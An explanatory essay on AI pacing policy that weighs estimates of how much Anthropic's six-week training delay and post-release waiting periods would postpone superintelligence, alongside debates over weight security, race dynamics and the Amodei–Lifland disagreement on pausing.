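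Even so, the training delay may do very little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than its current models do, a six-week delay would lose 6% of six weeks, or about two and a half days of research. Meanwhile, its researchers keep finding better training methods, which they can use when pretraining starts in January. This fits Kaplan's account that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. If progress depended mainly on larger training runs, the delay could set Anthropic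 back by up to six weeks.

Waiting before using a model for research has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping to build its successor a little later, and the delays add up. Lifland estimated how much later two milestones would arrive, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to do the same for superintelligence.

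| Wait after each new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

With a 60-day wait, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days. Gould and Bostock say the effect isn't larger because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the two-to-one ratio held for longer waits, gaining a year would require waiting nearly six months after every model. The wait would probably need to be even longer, since the longer wait in the table gains less time per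 day than the shorter one.

These numbers all come from one group's model and depend on how quickly AI takes over AI research. The simulated outcomes also vary widely around the median. But the reasoning behind the small effect of a training delay doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. A company that postpones one project while continuing its other research usually loses less time than the postponement lasts.

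Days of delay also don't fully measure what Anthropic is doing. If someone stole the next model's weights, defenders could have no time to prepare instead of half a year, and the delay is partly meant to prevent that. A six-week delay that made theft much less likely could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether its security improved that much.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that faking such a public commitment would be egregious and that someone inside would probably expose it. The chance of exposure gives outsiders some protection, but they would have more if they could check when a company starts a training run.

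After Anthropic temporarily slowed down on an earlier occasion, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026). He called the slowdown a good first step, but said companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. If only one company slows down, its rivals can reach a dangerous capability first. OpenAI had also delayed training in September, so Anthropic may have lost less ground than if OpenAI had continued at full speed.

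Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it leads the race and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The race model supports this reasoning, but any company can believe it is the careful one.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei prefers a rule that blocks the training or release of a model until its safeguards are good enough, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. That limit would slow research directly, whereas Amodei's rule works only if someone can reliably judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

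Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei writes in his essay that the right choices can make the risks very small. He thinks a complete stop is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

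Amodei's own figures give Lifland's argument some support. He puts American companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the extra year or two he once hoped for would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. His plan includes both coordination with China and export controls. A leading country could do a few months of extra work alone without losing its lead, but years of extra work would take longer than any lead measured so far.
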